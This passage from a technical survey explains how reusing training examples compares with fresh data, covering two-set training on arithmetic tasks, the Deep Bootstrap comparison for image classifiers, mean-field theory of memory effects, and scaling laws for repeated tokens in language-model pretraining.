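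Charton and Kempe then combined the two regimes in "two-set training". They chose a small random set of examples, drew each training example from it with probability p, and otherwise drew from the rest of the data. On the divisor task, the small set held 50,000 of the 100 million examples, and p was 0.25. After 600 million processed examples, the model had used each example in the small set about 3,000 times and each of the others 4.5 times. It predicted 69 divisors correctly, more than any model in the table. When the other examples were fresh, the model predicted 67 correctly, compared with 25 for training on fresh data alone.

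When 2.5 million examples were repeated within a stream of fresh ones, 58% of multiplication runs reached 99% accuracy. On eigenvalues, 9 of 105 runs with repeated examples exceeded 60% accuracy, while none of the five runs on fresh data learned anything.

With a fresh stream, two-set training minimises neither the empirical nor the population loss. If S is the repeated set, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of

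p·F_S(w) + (1 − p)·F(w).

The second term penalises a model that memorises S and does worse on new examples, which fits the observation that 3,000 repetitions did little harm. But this objective does not explain why adding F_S speeds up learning.

Charton and Kempe found that choosing the repeated examples for their content brought little or no improvement over choosing them at random. Replacing them with others after 10 to 100 repetitions made no difference. But the models failed to learn when each batch came entirely from one of the two sets, even though the gradient, averaged over both kinds of batch, is the same as with mixed batches.

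The single-index theory does not explain these results well. It relies on the weights still containing an example's label when that example returns, immediately or in the next step. In two-set training on divisors, an example returned only about once every 200,000 examples, or 3,000 batches. The models also predicted tokens from a fixed vocabulary with cross-entropy loss. In multiplication, the answer is one of 67 tokens, represented as a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every function of the answer is a weighted sum of the list's entries, so gradients on fresh data are not limited to one fixed numerical label. Charton and Kempe leave open how a transformer comes to treat examples it has trained on differently from new ones.

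### Repetition and sparse attention

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers a more promising explanation. In a transformer, attention determines how much each token in a sequence contributes to the output. Some tasks require sparse attention, in which only a few tokens matter.

In the simplest task, the input is a sequence of T random tokens, each a vector with d entries. The correct output is a fixed linear function W* of the last token, and the model has to learn both W* and where to attend. Attention is spread evenly at first, so the last token has a weight of only 1/T and the model learns W* slowly. Until the model has learned part of W*, attending more to the last token also doesn't reduce the loss. The loss therefore stays on a plateau for a time roughly proportional to T√d, then drops suddenly as better attention and a better estimate of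 W* reinforce each other.

Zucchet and colleagues studied two kinds of repetition. If the relevant token appears B times in the same sequence, it starts with B times the weight, and the plateau becomes about B times shorter. Alternatively, one particular token can take the relevant position in a fraction p of all sequences. The model then learns quickly what W* does to this token, which sharpens its attention and helps it learn the rest of W*. The length of the plateau becomes proportional to

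T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²).

For d = 64 and p = 0.5, the plateau is about a quarter as long as it is without repetition. The plateau also ends sooner when the model is tested on sequences without the repeated token. The advantage is temporary, because the model eventually learns the other directions of W* more slowly than it would from varied data. In more realistic networks, repetition can also cause overfitting.

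Two-layer transformers trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, showed the same trends with different exponents. For repetition within a sequence, the length of the plateau grew as d^1.29 · (T/B)^0.80. Repetition across sequences also shortened the plateau, especially for large d, but no simple power law fitted the measurements. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed the main effects on a second task, in which a model must recall associations given earlier in the sequence.

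This analysis describes training on the population loss, with an endless supply of new sequences in which one token is unusually common. Learning is therefore faster because the distribution is more concentrated, and no complete example has to repeat. Two-set training also concentrates the distribution, and the multiplication models likewise learned in sudden jumps after long plateaus. The theory would explain why the content of the repeated examples hardly matters. But nobody has shown that sparse attention causes the delay in learning the arithmetic tasks. The theory models only the average gradient, so it cannot explain why the repeated and new examples have to share a batch.

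## The same network trained on a fixed set and on fresh data

The arithmetic experiments compared networks that had processed the same number of examples, with some networks seeing repeated examples and others fresh ones. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, made the same comparison for image classifiers and used it as the basis for a general method of analysing test error. On their tasks, a network trained for many epochs on a fixed set usually did about as well on new images as the same network trained for the same number of steps on fresh images, until the first network had almost fitted its training set.

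### Two ways to split test error

Splitting test error into training error and the generalisation gap helps little with large networks, which often reach zero training error. The gap then equals the test error, so explaining one means explaining the other. The usual tools for bounding the gap, such as uniform convergence and stability, tend to give vacuous bounds for these networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues replace the training error with the test error of a second network. It has the same architecture, batch size and step-size schedule, and trains for the same number of steps, but every batch is fresh:

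test error = test error of the fresh-data run + bootstrap error.

The bootstrap error is the difference between the two runs' error rates on new images. Suppose the network trained on a fixed set misclassifies 10% of new images and none of its training images, so its generalisation gap is 10 percentage points. If the fresh-data run misclassifies 9% of new images, the bootstrap error is one point. The network would still make the other nine points of error after this many steps with unlimited data.

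The name comes from the bootstrap in statistics, which imitates new draws from a population by resampling an existing sample. SGD on a fixed set does much the same when it reuses examples.

The first term depends only on how quickly SGD lowers the population loss, which is an optimisation question. Neither term has a complete theory for deep networks, so the split is useful mainly if the bootstrap error is small, and we have to measure the error to find out whether it is.

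### Soft error and the stopping rule

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each label. Nakkiran and colleagues measure soft error, which is one minus the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 for a picture of a cat, its ordinary error on that picture is 0 and its soft error is 0.3.

They chose soft error partly because it often gave a smaller bootstrap error, and partly because of noisy labels. Suppose 80% of images of a certain kind are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog". With enough fresh data, a network learns these probabilities and always answers "cat", so it is wrong 20% of the time. A network that fits every label in a fixed set tends to reproduce the noise on new images, answering "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, so it is wrong in 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 32% of cases. The soft error is 0.32 for both networks.

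Soft error therefore hides a 12-point difference in this example, which would matter to anyone using the classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues also report ordinary error for several of their experiments. The two runs were often reasonably close on this measure too, but less consistently than on soft error.

The comparison ends when the fixed-set run reaches 1% training error or completes the planned number of epochs, whichever comes first. Once the fixed-set run reaches 1% training error, its test error hardly changes, while the fresh-data run can keep improving. The claim is therefore only that reusing samples does little harm to test error while the network is still learning from the fixed set.

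### Six million synthetic images

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Matching 100 epochs of training on it with fresh data would take 5 million images, so Nakkiran and colleagues built a synthetic substitute, CIFAR-5m. They generated 6 million images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10. They labelled the images with a separate classifier that was 98.5% accurate, then used 5 million for training and kept the rest for testing.

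In the main comparison, one run made 100 passes over 50,000 of these images and the other made a single pass over all 5 million. With batches of 128, each took about 39,000 steps. The two runs' test soft errors stayed close throughout training for three very different architectures: a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a fully connected network and a vision transformer. Further runs with other standard architectures and three initial learning rates gave similar results.

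Nakkiran and colleagues then sampled 500 convolutional architectures, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, at random from a published search space. At the end of training, the soft errors of each network's two runs were often within 3 percentage points of each other, although one run had used 100 times as many distinct images.

The synthetic images may be less varied than real photographs. If so, 50,000 samples would cover the generator's output better than they would cover real photographs, and the bootstrap error would be too small. The table shows how well ResNet-18 transfers between the two datasets after training on 50,000 images from one of them.

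| Training images | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-5m |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-5m | 11.0% | 10.6% |

The synthetic images are similar enough to real photographs to be useful, but a network trained on them makes more than twice as many errors on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. It even does slightly worse than that network on synthetic images.

A second experiment used real photographs from ImageNet. Nakkiran and colleagues merged 63 classes of hunting dogs and 59 classes of birds into a two-class task with 155,000 images. The fixed-set runs trained on 10,000 images for 120 epochs. A true fresh-data run would have needed 1.2 million images, so they made nearly eight passes over the full set, with random crops and flips to vary each image. The two kinds of run again had similar test errors across architectures. This experiment avoids the problem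 of synthetic images, but it compares heavy reuse with lighter reuse. The task is also easy, since ResNet-18 reaches 95% accuracy with the 10,000 images.

### Do fast learners generalise better?

If the bootstrap error is small, an architecture that learns quickly from fresh data should also generalise well from a fixed set. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network of 6.6 million parameters and a fully connected one of 1.17 billion. The fully connected network can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both reached nearly zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images.

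The convolutional network also lowered its test error much faster in the fresh-data runs, so its advantage appears even when there is no fixed training set to fit. For both architectures, the fixed-set and fresh-data runs had nearly identical test errors. The usual explanation for the advantage, implicit bias, concerns a fixed training set: many settings of the weights fit it, and SGD finds better ones in the convolutional network.

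Pretraining had a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues took an early and a final checkpoint of Image-GPT, a transformer trained to generate images, and trained each further on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. The final checkpoint generalised better from the fixed set and learned faster from fresh data. This view may also explain why the same designs work at very different scales. ResNet-101 can fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images but not a billion Instagram images, and it is competitive on both.

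Sedghi and Nakkiran (2021), in *A New Lens on Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, say that a good method should learn quickly on fresh data but not fit the fixed set too quickly. If T₀ is the step at which the training error on the fixed set reaches 1%, the final soft error of that run is roughly that of the fresh-data run at step T₀, so a later T₀ leaves more time to improve. Larger training sets and data augmentation both help mainly by delaying T₀. A larger training set also reduces the bootstrap error, but that effect was smaller in the experiments.

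Nobody can yet predict from an architecture how fast it will learn from fresh data or when it will fit a given training set, so the account explains one unknown in terms of two others. But both of these are questions about optimisation, and a developer can measure T₀ without any test data.

### Where the two runs differ

Even on CIFAR-5m, the two runs end with different models, and their cross-entropy losses diverge sharply. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. As a network fits a fixed set, its weights keep growing and it becomes very confident even when it is wrong. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the soft error rises only from 0.9 to 0.999, but the loss triples from 2.3 to 6.9. Reusing data therefore substantially raises the population loss here, and this is the quantity in most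 of the theorems above.

The bootstrap error was also larger for small training sets and without data augmentation. It can be large in simple problems too. Nakkiran and colleagues fitted linear models with 1,000 inputs, of which ten had variance 1 and the rest 0.1. When the target was one of the inputs and the training set had 20 examples, training on fresh data gave a much lower test error than training on the fixed set. When the target was the sign of that input and there were 100 examples, the bootstrap error stayed small even as the generalisation gap grew. No linear model can fit the target exactly in the second problem, which limits how far fresh data can reduce the test error.

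Reusing data can also work better than training on fresh data, which makes the bootstrap error negative, as in Charton and Kempe's multiplication task. The small bootstrap errors found for image classifiers therefore don't hold for all tasks.

### Why the test errors can stay close

No theorem explains why the two test errors stay close for deep networks, but there are results for kernel least squares. This method fits a linear model to a fixed, possibly infinite set of features and approximates very wide networks whose weights barely move in training. In *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-Dimensional Kernel Methods*, Ghosh, Mei and Yu (2021) compared training on a sample with training on the whole population. They proved that in a middle stage of training, the two test errors remain close although the training error on the sample is already much lower.

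The earlier example of estimating a mean μ from n points with variance 1 shows how this can happen. Start at zero and run full-batch gradient descent until the model has covered a fraction a of the distance to the sample mean x̄. The same number of steps on the population loss covers the same fraction of the distance to μ. The two models are a·x̄ and a·μ, and a short calculation gives

- expected generalisation gap = a/n, and
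- expected bootstrap error = a²/(2n), measured in population loss.

When a is 0.1, the generalisation gap is 20 times the bootstrap error. A wide network learns a very large number of directions slowly. Together they can lower the training loss a great deal while barely raising the test loss, because each has moved only slightly towards the noise in its sample.

Ghosh and colleagues' proof applies to data on a high-dimensional sphere. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) gives a more general explanation, using regression with a gradually weakening penalty to represent longer training. On images of handwritten digits, the error curves for all training-set sizes overlapped at first and separated later, much like those of ResNets on CIFAR-10.

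Kernel theory doesn't support every part of the Deep Bootstrap account, however. Ghosh and colleagues also give an example with two kernels showing that faster training isn't necessary for better generalisation. The link between speed and generalisation in image networks may therefore depend on the architectures and tasks tested so far.

### Gradient noise in one epoch and in many

A smaller batch gives a noisier gradient. In training over many epochs, this noise often leads to a better final model, and many researchers have tried to explain why. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, asked whether the noise also helps in single-epoch training. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, and the language model GPT-2-small on web text, each with several batch sizes.

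When training reused a fixed dataset, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first but then levelled off, and small batches eventually reached a lower loss. With fresh data, small batches lost this advantage, and larger batches gave a lower loss after any given number of steps. The fixed-set curves also followed the fresh-data curves early in training, which extends Nakkiran and colleagues' observation to text.

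Comparing runs at equal numbers of steps favours large batches, because a batch of 512 uses 16 times as many examples as a batch of 32. Vyas and colleagues chose this comparison to separate the effect of noise on the model from the computation needed for gradients. Small batches can still reach a given loss with less computation. The experiments show only that the noise from small batches brings no further benefit when the data are fresh.

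For a quadratic loss, this is because noise only adds a fluctuation error, as in the earlier comparison of SGD with gradient descent for least squares.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the noise from small batches could in principle lead training to a quite different model. Vyas and colleagues tested this by starting a run with small batches and switching to large ones partway through. On fresh data, the loss dropped sharply after the switch and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, sometimes with a delay. After the switch, the network's predictions differed from those of a large-batch network at the same loss by about as much as the predictions of two large-batch networks with different random starting weights differ from each other. Vyas and colleagues call this shared route the "golden path".

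The evidence covers three datasets, and the ImageNet runs used ten epochs with augmentation rather than one. The hypothesis also fails on some artificial problems, where noise helps SGD escape from a poor minimum. Regularisation can still help on fresh data, since weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, sometimes improved single-epoch training in the same study. But theories in which gradient noise selects a better model seem to apply only to repeated data. A developer with little data has a reason to try small batches even when they leave the hardware partly idle, whereas in a single-epoch run the choice of batch size depends mainly on cost and stability.

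### Following a few averages instead of every weight

These experiments show that runs on fixed and fresh data eventually differ, but not when or why. Statistical physicists began working on this question in the 1990s by describing large networks with a few averages. In 1995, David Saad and Sara Solla derived equations for these averages in a two-layer network that receives a fresh random example at every step. They assumed that another network of the same kind, the teacher, produces the labels.

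The relevant averages are the overlaps, the inner products between the weight vectors of the neurons in the two networks. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed. A fresh input x is independent of the current weights, so the values ⟨w, x⟩ that enter the neurons are jointly normal, and the overlaps determine their covariances. The overlaps therefore determine the average effect of the next step, including how it changes the overlaps. When the input dimension is large, random fluctuations become negligible, and a small set of differential equations predicts the whole run.

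Reusing examples invalidates this argument at the same step where it invalidates the one-pass proof. A reused input has already influenced the weights, so ⟨w, x⟩ no longer has the distribution that the overlaps imply. Two networks with identical overlaps can respond differently to the same reused example because their training histories differ.

Sollich and Barber (1996), in *Online Learning from Finite Training Sets*, calculated the exact generalisation error throughout training for a linear network with many weights, trained at each step on one example picked at random from a fixed set. They call this "online" learning because each update uses one example, whereas Vyas and colleagues use the word for a single pass. The calculation does not assume tiny steps. With the best step size for a given training time, the network generalised essentially as well as one trained on the full batch. When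 there were about as many examples as weights, SGD could also take larger steps without losing final accuracy or speed.

*On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets in Nonlinear Networks* (Sollich and Barber, 1997) extended the equations to two-layer networks. The extension is exact only if the network is linear or the training set is infinite. In early simulations, it captured some effects of a finite training set, but perhaps not those of local minima.

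*On-Line Learning with Restricted Training Sets* (Rae, Sollich and Coolen, 1998) gives another exact solution, for the Hebbian rule, which adds a multiple of the input times its label to the weights. This update does not depend on the current model, so an example changes the weights in the same way each time it is used. Gradient descent is harder to analyse because its update depends on the current prediction, which earlier visits to the example have already changed. The calculation does not carry over to such rules.

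### How reuse creates a memory

In a linear model trained on squared error with inputs of length 1, one SGD step of size 0.1 on an example reduces the error on that example by 10%. On a new random input with 1,000 coordinates, the same step changes the prediction by only about 0.3% of the original error, up or down at random. If training returns to the first example, the error and gradient are therefore smaller than they would be on a new example. Later steps on other examples may weaken this effect, but they don't necessarily erase it.

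Dynamical mean-field theory, a method that physicists developed for disordered magnets, adds up all such traces. It replaces a very large network with a single typical weight θ, and the rest of the network with average forces and random ones. In the version by Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, the equation has the form

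rate of change of θ at time t = present force + random force − ∫ R(t, s) θ(s) ds,

where the integral runs over all earlier times s. The response function R(t, s) measures how much a small change in the predictions at time s still affects the gradients at time t. The integral is the memory term. As the number of examples per parameter goes to infinity, R vanishes. Small batches then almost never contain an old example, and the equation reduces to the one for fresh data, in which only the present matters.

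Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, found the same kind of memory term in networks with many layers but no non-linear activations. When full-batch training reuses the same data at every step, this term slowly creates a gap between training and test loss. Its coefficient is the number of input dimensions divided by the number of examples. Networks fit small datasets faster, and their test loss can rise if training goes on too long. The term is absent when training uses fresh batches. Small batches slow training, but they set no lower limit on the loss as long as training remains stable.

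The effect can be large in linear regression. Nishiyama and Imaizumi give formulas for training and test error that are exact for random inputs in the limit of many parameters. With two examples per parameter, label noise of variance σ² and negligible gradient noise, long training brings the mean squared training error down to σ²/2 and leaves the test error at 2σ². On fresh data both would approach σ². Under the same formulas, the generalisation gap grows in proportion to t early in training, while the bootstrap error grows only in proportion to t², as in the estimation of a mean.

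For non-linear models, Nishiyama and Imaizumi's equations describe a continuous random process that only approximates SGD, and their proof covers only a limited training time. In a test on logistic regression with 1,024 parameters, 2,048 examples and batches of ten, the predicted error curves agreed well with the average of ten SGD runs.

### Learning first, overfitting later

Montanari and Urbani (2025) used this theory in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* to work out when a non-linear network starts to overfit. Their network has m neurons and d inputs, and its output is the average of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by a second-layer weight. Each label is a function of the input along one hidden direction, as in the single-index model, plus random noise. The network trains on n fixed examples by gradient flow, the limit of full-batch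 gradient descent with tiny steps. The ratio α = n/(md) stays fixed as the network grows.

If the second-layer weights start small, training goes through three stages:

| Training time t | Training error | Test error | Average size of second-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of order 1 | falls | falls with it | of order 1 |
| Between 1 and m | falls slowly | roughly constant | between 1 and √m |
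| Of order m or more | falls to zero | rises | of order √m |

In the first stage, the network learns the hidden direction and behaves as if it were training on the population loss. When the activation suits the target, its test error comes close to the minimum that the label noise allows, so fresh data could not improve it much. In the last stage, the network fits the noise and loses most of its alignment with the hidden direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning". It ends up about as accurate as a method with fixed features, which does not learn the direction.

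Overfitting comes late because it requires large weights. Peter Bartlett proved that the ability of such a network to fit random labels is at most proportional to the average size of its second-layer weights times √(d/n). Since n = αmd, this factor equals 1/√(αm), so the weights must reach order √m before the network can fit noise. A network 100 times wider needs weights ten times as large, and gradient flow increases them only slowly.

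If the second-layer weights start at order √m instead, the network largely skips the first stage and learns little more than the best linear approximation to the target before it begins to fit noise. With the same data and architecture, the initial weights can therefore determine whether learning and overfitting happen in separate stages.

The three stages come from an approximation that replaces the network's errors with normally distributed random functions. SGD runs on actual networks with 200 inputs agreed well with the approximation. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without this approximation, that for bounded activations and small initial weights the generalisation gap stays small as long as t is well below m^(1/4). The proof therefore guarantees a small gap for about twice as long when the network is 16 times as wide, while the approximate theory predicts about 16 times as long.

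Wider networks start to overfit later in this theory. The theory also assumes that n grows in proportion to m, so a network with twice as many neurons trains on twice as many examples. The result therefore does not imply that adding neurons delays overfitting on a dataset of fixed size.

The theory also covers noisy labels, which the CIFAR-5m experiments did not test. With such labels, the test error rises while the training error is still falling towards zero, so the two runs can diverge well before the training error is close enough to zero to trigger a stopping rule. In CIFAR-5m, a fixed classifier assigned every label. Some labels are wrong, but they depend on the image in a consistent way, so a network can learn even the mistakes as a pattern and has little random noise to fit.

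## How much a repeated token is worth in language-model training

For image classifiers, Nakkiran and colleagues found that reused images gave almost the same test error as fresh ones until the network had nearly fitted its training set. Developers of language models could ignore the effects of reuse for years, because they had more text than they had the computing power to process. Now that good text is running short, several research groups have measured what a repeated token is worth. Training on a token a second time helps nearly as much as training on a new one. The benefit of further repeats then falls at a rate that depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter.

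### Why pretraining kept to one pass

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. For runs of one epoch, the loss on new text roughly follows the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and co-workers fitted in 2022 and which bears the name of one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. A repeated token takes as much computation as a fresh one and usually improves the model less, so a developer with unused text has little reason to repeat any.

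Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) note in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that most earlier large language models trained for a single epoch. The main exception was Galactica, a model for scientific text that made 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also note that some researchers advised against reusing data. In a 2022 experiment by Danny Hernandez and co-workers, for example, repeating just 0.1% of the data 100 times clearly degraded the model.

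The supply of text has since become a limit. By the Chinchilla law, a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages have far less. One filtered web corpus contains on the order of 100 million tokens of Basque or Slovenian. Even in English, developers now increase repetition by filtering web text aggressively, showing curated text more often than the rest and training on small specialised corpora, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*.

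### Effective data

A model trained for R epochs on U distinct tokens processes D = RU tokens in total. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how the loss depends on R. In their largest comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

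To turn such results into a formula, they assumed that each further use of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the previous use. The values then form a geometric series, whose sum is approximately

D_eff = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))].

This effective amount of data replaces D in the Chinchilla law. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.39, so each use of a token is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four epochs on the same data are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh data, and 16 epochs are worth 10.6. Further repetition can never raise the total above 16.4 epochs of fresh data.

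Estimates of the constant R* vary widely. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.75 when they fitted the same formula to their own runs, and 23.82 when they refitted it to Muennighoff and colleagues' data with a Chinchilla law estimated from the same experiments. Sixteen epochs would be worth 7.6 fresh epochs under the first estimate and 12.1 under the second.

Muennighoff and colleagues also left out most of the runs in which extra epochs or parameters had raised the loss. They argued that developers can avoid this by stopping earlier or choosing a smaller model. That is reasonable, but developers cannot use the formula to decide when to stop, because it predicts that more epochs always help at least slightly.

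### Measuring value and cost separately

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured repetition without assuming a formula for effective data. They compared each repeated run with two one-epoch runs of a model of the same size:

- The data-matched run trains once on the same U tokens. The comparison gives the benefit of continuing to train on old data.
- The compute-matched run trains once on D fresh tokens. The comparison gives the cost of having old data instead of new.

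To express the benefit in tokens, they looked up how many fresh tokens, U_eq, would bring a one-epoch run to the same loss as the repeated run. The value of a repeated token is

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U),

where η no longer stands for the step size. It is 1 if repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones and 0 if they are worthless. The cost is the repeated run's loss minus that of the compute-matched run. Both losses are in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of new text.

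One of their models, with about 59 million parameters, reached 1.0308 bits per byte after two passes over 25 billion tokens. A single pass over 50 billion fresh tokens reached 1.0296, which is 0.0012 lower, and about 46.2 billion fresh tokens would have been enough to match the repeated run. A repeated token was therefore worth (46.2 − 25)/(50 − 25) = 0.85 of a fresh one. This estimate is imprecise because the loss curve is so flat here. Moving the repeated run's loss by 0.002 in either direction gives values from 0.63 to 1.12.

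The main experiment used web text and five models with 23 to 361 million parameters, not counting embeddings (the vectors that represent the vocabulary). Runs processed 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, in up to 16 epochs. With two epochs, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one at every training length. With eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token fell to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but only to about 0.65 at 300.

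The cost followed a simple law across all five sizes:

excess loss = 0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U.

In this formula, N counts all parameters, including embeddings, and z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. If a run processes 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, which is roughly the compute-optimal ratio, then four epochs leave five distinct tokens per parameter. So z = 3/5, and the penalty for repetition is about 0.012 bits per byte. This agrees with the finding that four epochs are almost as good as fresh data. With 16 epochs at the same ratio, z is 12 and the penalty is about 0.29. At 300 tokens per parameter, however, the penalty for 16 epochs is only about 0.016.

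Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It is approximately

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24,

where N now leaves out embeddings and D includes the repeated tokens. The formula gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. It runs slightly high for short runs, since the measured counts were between 4.0 and 5.3 for all lengths up to 20 tokens per parameter.

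The critical count rises as the dataset grows because the penalty for repetition falls faster than the benefit of fresh data. If a developer doubles the distinct tokens but keeps the same model and number of epochs, the penalty falls by about half. The data term of the Chinchilla law falls by only 12%, because its exponent β was about 0.19 in these experiments. Repetition therefore loses a smaller share of the improvement that fresh data would have given. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* likewise reported that a model of fixed size tolerates more repetition as the dataset grows.

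The same measurements suggest that, for a fixed pool of text, the best model size and the best number of epochs both grow roughly as the square root of computation, until the loss stops improving close to the critical count. The loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million distinct tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion. Near the optimum, the exact split of computation between model size and epochs hardly matters. Choosing it as if repeated tokens were fresh raises the predicted loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte.

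### When repetition raises the loss

If a formula converts repeated data into an effective amount of fresh data between U and D, its predicted loss always lies between that of one epoch on D fresh tokens and that of one epoch on U tokens. Whatever its constants, it therefore cannot represent a run that ends with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same data. Such runs are common under heavy repetition. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single epoch on the same data, 21 ended with a higher loss, by up to 3.21 bits per byte.

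Lovelace and colleagues avoid the limit by treating the benefit and the harm of repetition as separate terms. They keep D = RU in the Chinchilla law, as if every token were fresh, and add a penalty of P · (R − 1)N/U. On their multi-epoch runs, this version explained 95% of the variation in loss with one extra constant, while the effective-data formula explained 58%. A version with four constants explained 99%. Its penalty grows as (R − 1)^1.675, so each additional epoch does more harm than the one before.

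For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens, the flexible version gives these contributions to the loss, in nats per token:

| Epochs | Cost of limited data | Repetition penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Sixteen epochs are worse than four in this example, but still much better than one.

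The size of the penalty depends on regularisation. When Lovelace and colleagues increased weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%. Strong weight decay also raised the loss of single-epoch runs, so it pays off only when a developer has much more computation than data. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the recommended setup reached a perplexity of 20.3 with strong weight decay and 23.1 with the usual amount. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, or the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is in effect guessing.)

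Konwoo Kim and co-workers studied the extreme case of fixed data and unlimited computation in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025). Lovelace and colleagues report that Kim's team found the best weight decay in this case can be ten times as large as in standard practice. Chai and Xiong add that combining strong weight decay with ensembling, which averages the predictions of several separately trained models, can keep lowering the loss as models grow on the same data. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay in their own runs, so their critical epoch counts may be too low for a well-regularised model.

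### Model size and the quantity held fixed

Published results on model size seem to conflict. Fuzhao Xue and co-workers reported in 2023 that larger models suffer more from repetition, while Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs nearly harmless even for their largest models. Chai and Xiong explain this through z. Since z contains the ratio N/U, the effect of a larger model depends on whether the dataset grows with it. They tested three cases on web text:

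| Held fixed as the model grows | Change in z | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion distinct tokens | grows with N | best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter | falls slightly | best number of epochs stays between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| 20 training tokens per parameter, half of them from a subset used eight times | falls slightly | cost falls from 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters to 0.022 at 1.2 billion |

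In the last two cases, z falls slightly because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. Xue and colleagues kept the dataset fixed, as in the first case, so their larger models had a larger z. In their comparison, Muennighoff and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter at every size, so four epochs always gave a z of roughly 0.6.

However, in a separate set of runs on mixed text, Chai and Xiong had to add a factor for model size to the law. With this factor, the penalty for a model ten times as large is only about a third as big at the same z.

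A second disagreement is about how to divide computation between model size and epochs when data are scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla law implies, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer epochs. They traced the difference to the earlier study's Chinchilla constants, which came from another group's experiments and explained only 71% of the variation among that study's one-epoch runs. When the constants were fitted to those runs instead, they explained 99%, and larger models were also better under the earlier formula.

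They then trained the models recommended for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, optimal under the earlier formula, reached a perplexity of 19.3. One with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, optimal under their own law, reached 17.7. The second run processed less than one token per parameter, far outside the range of Chai and Xiong's main experiment, so it does not contradict Chai and Xiong's advice to increase model size and epochs together.

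Some results still conflict after accounting for what each study holds fixed. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report that substituting computation for data helps less as model size and the amount of available data increase. In Chai and Xiong's measurements, by contrast, repeated tokens become more valuable as training tokens per parameter increase. Qin and colleagues infer the value from a fitted law, and where the loss curve is flat, small errors in such a law can greatly change the inferred value. They also tuned weight decay for each run. Either difference might explain the opposite trends, but nobody has tested which one does.

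### Order, concentration and type of text

Two runs with the same N, U and R can still end with very different losses. Chai and Xiong divided a billion tokens into shards and trained models of 59 to 511 million parameters on them in different orders. Repeating each shard several times before moving on to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with ordinary epochs. Shuffling the shards within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Language models therefore differ from the single-index networks that benefited from two consecutive steps on the same example.

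Consecutive repetition also nearly eliminated the generalisation gap, the difference in loss between new text and training text. With 511 million parameters and eight epochs, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte, even though the loss on new text was higher. By the end of the run, the model had probably forgotten much of what it memorised from the early shards. Comparing training orders by the gap alone would have made the worse one look better.

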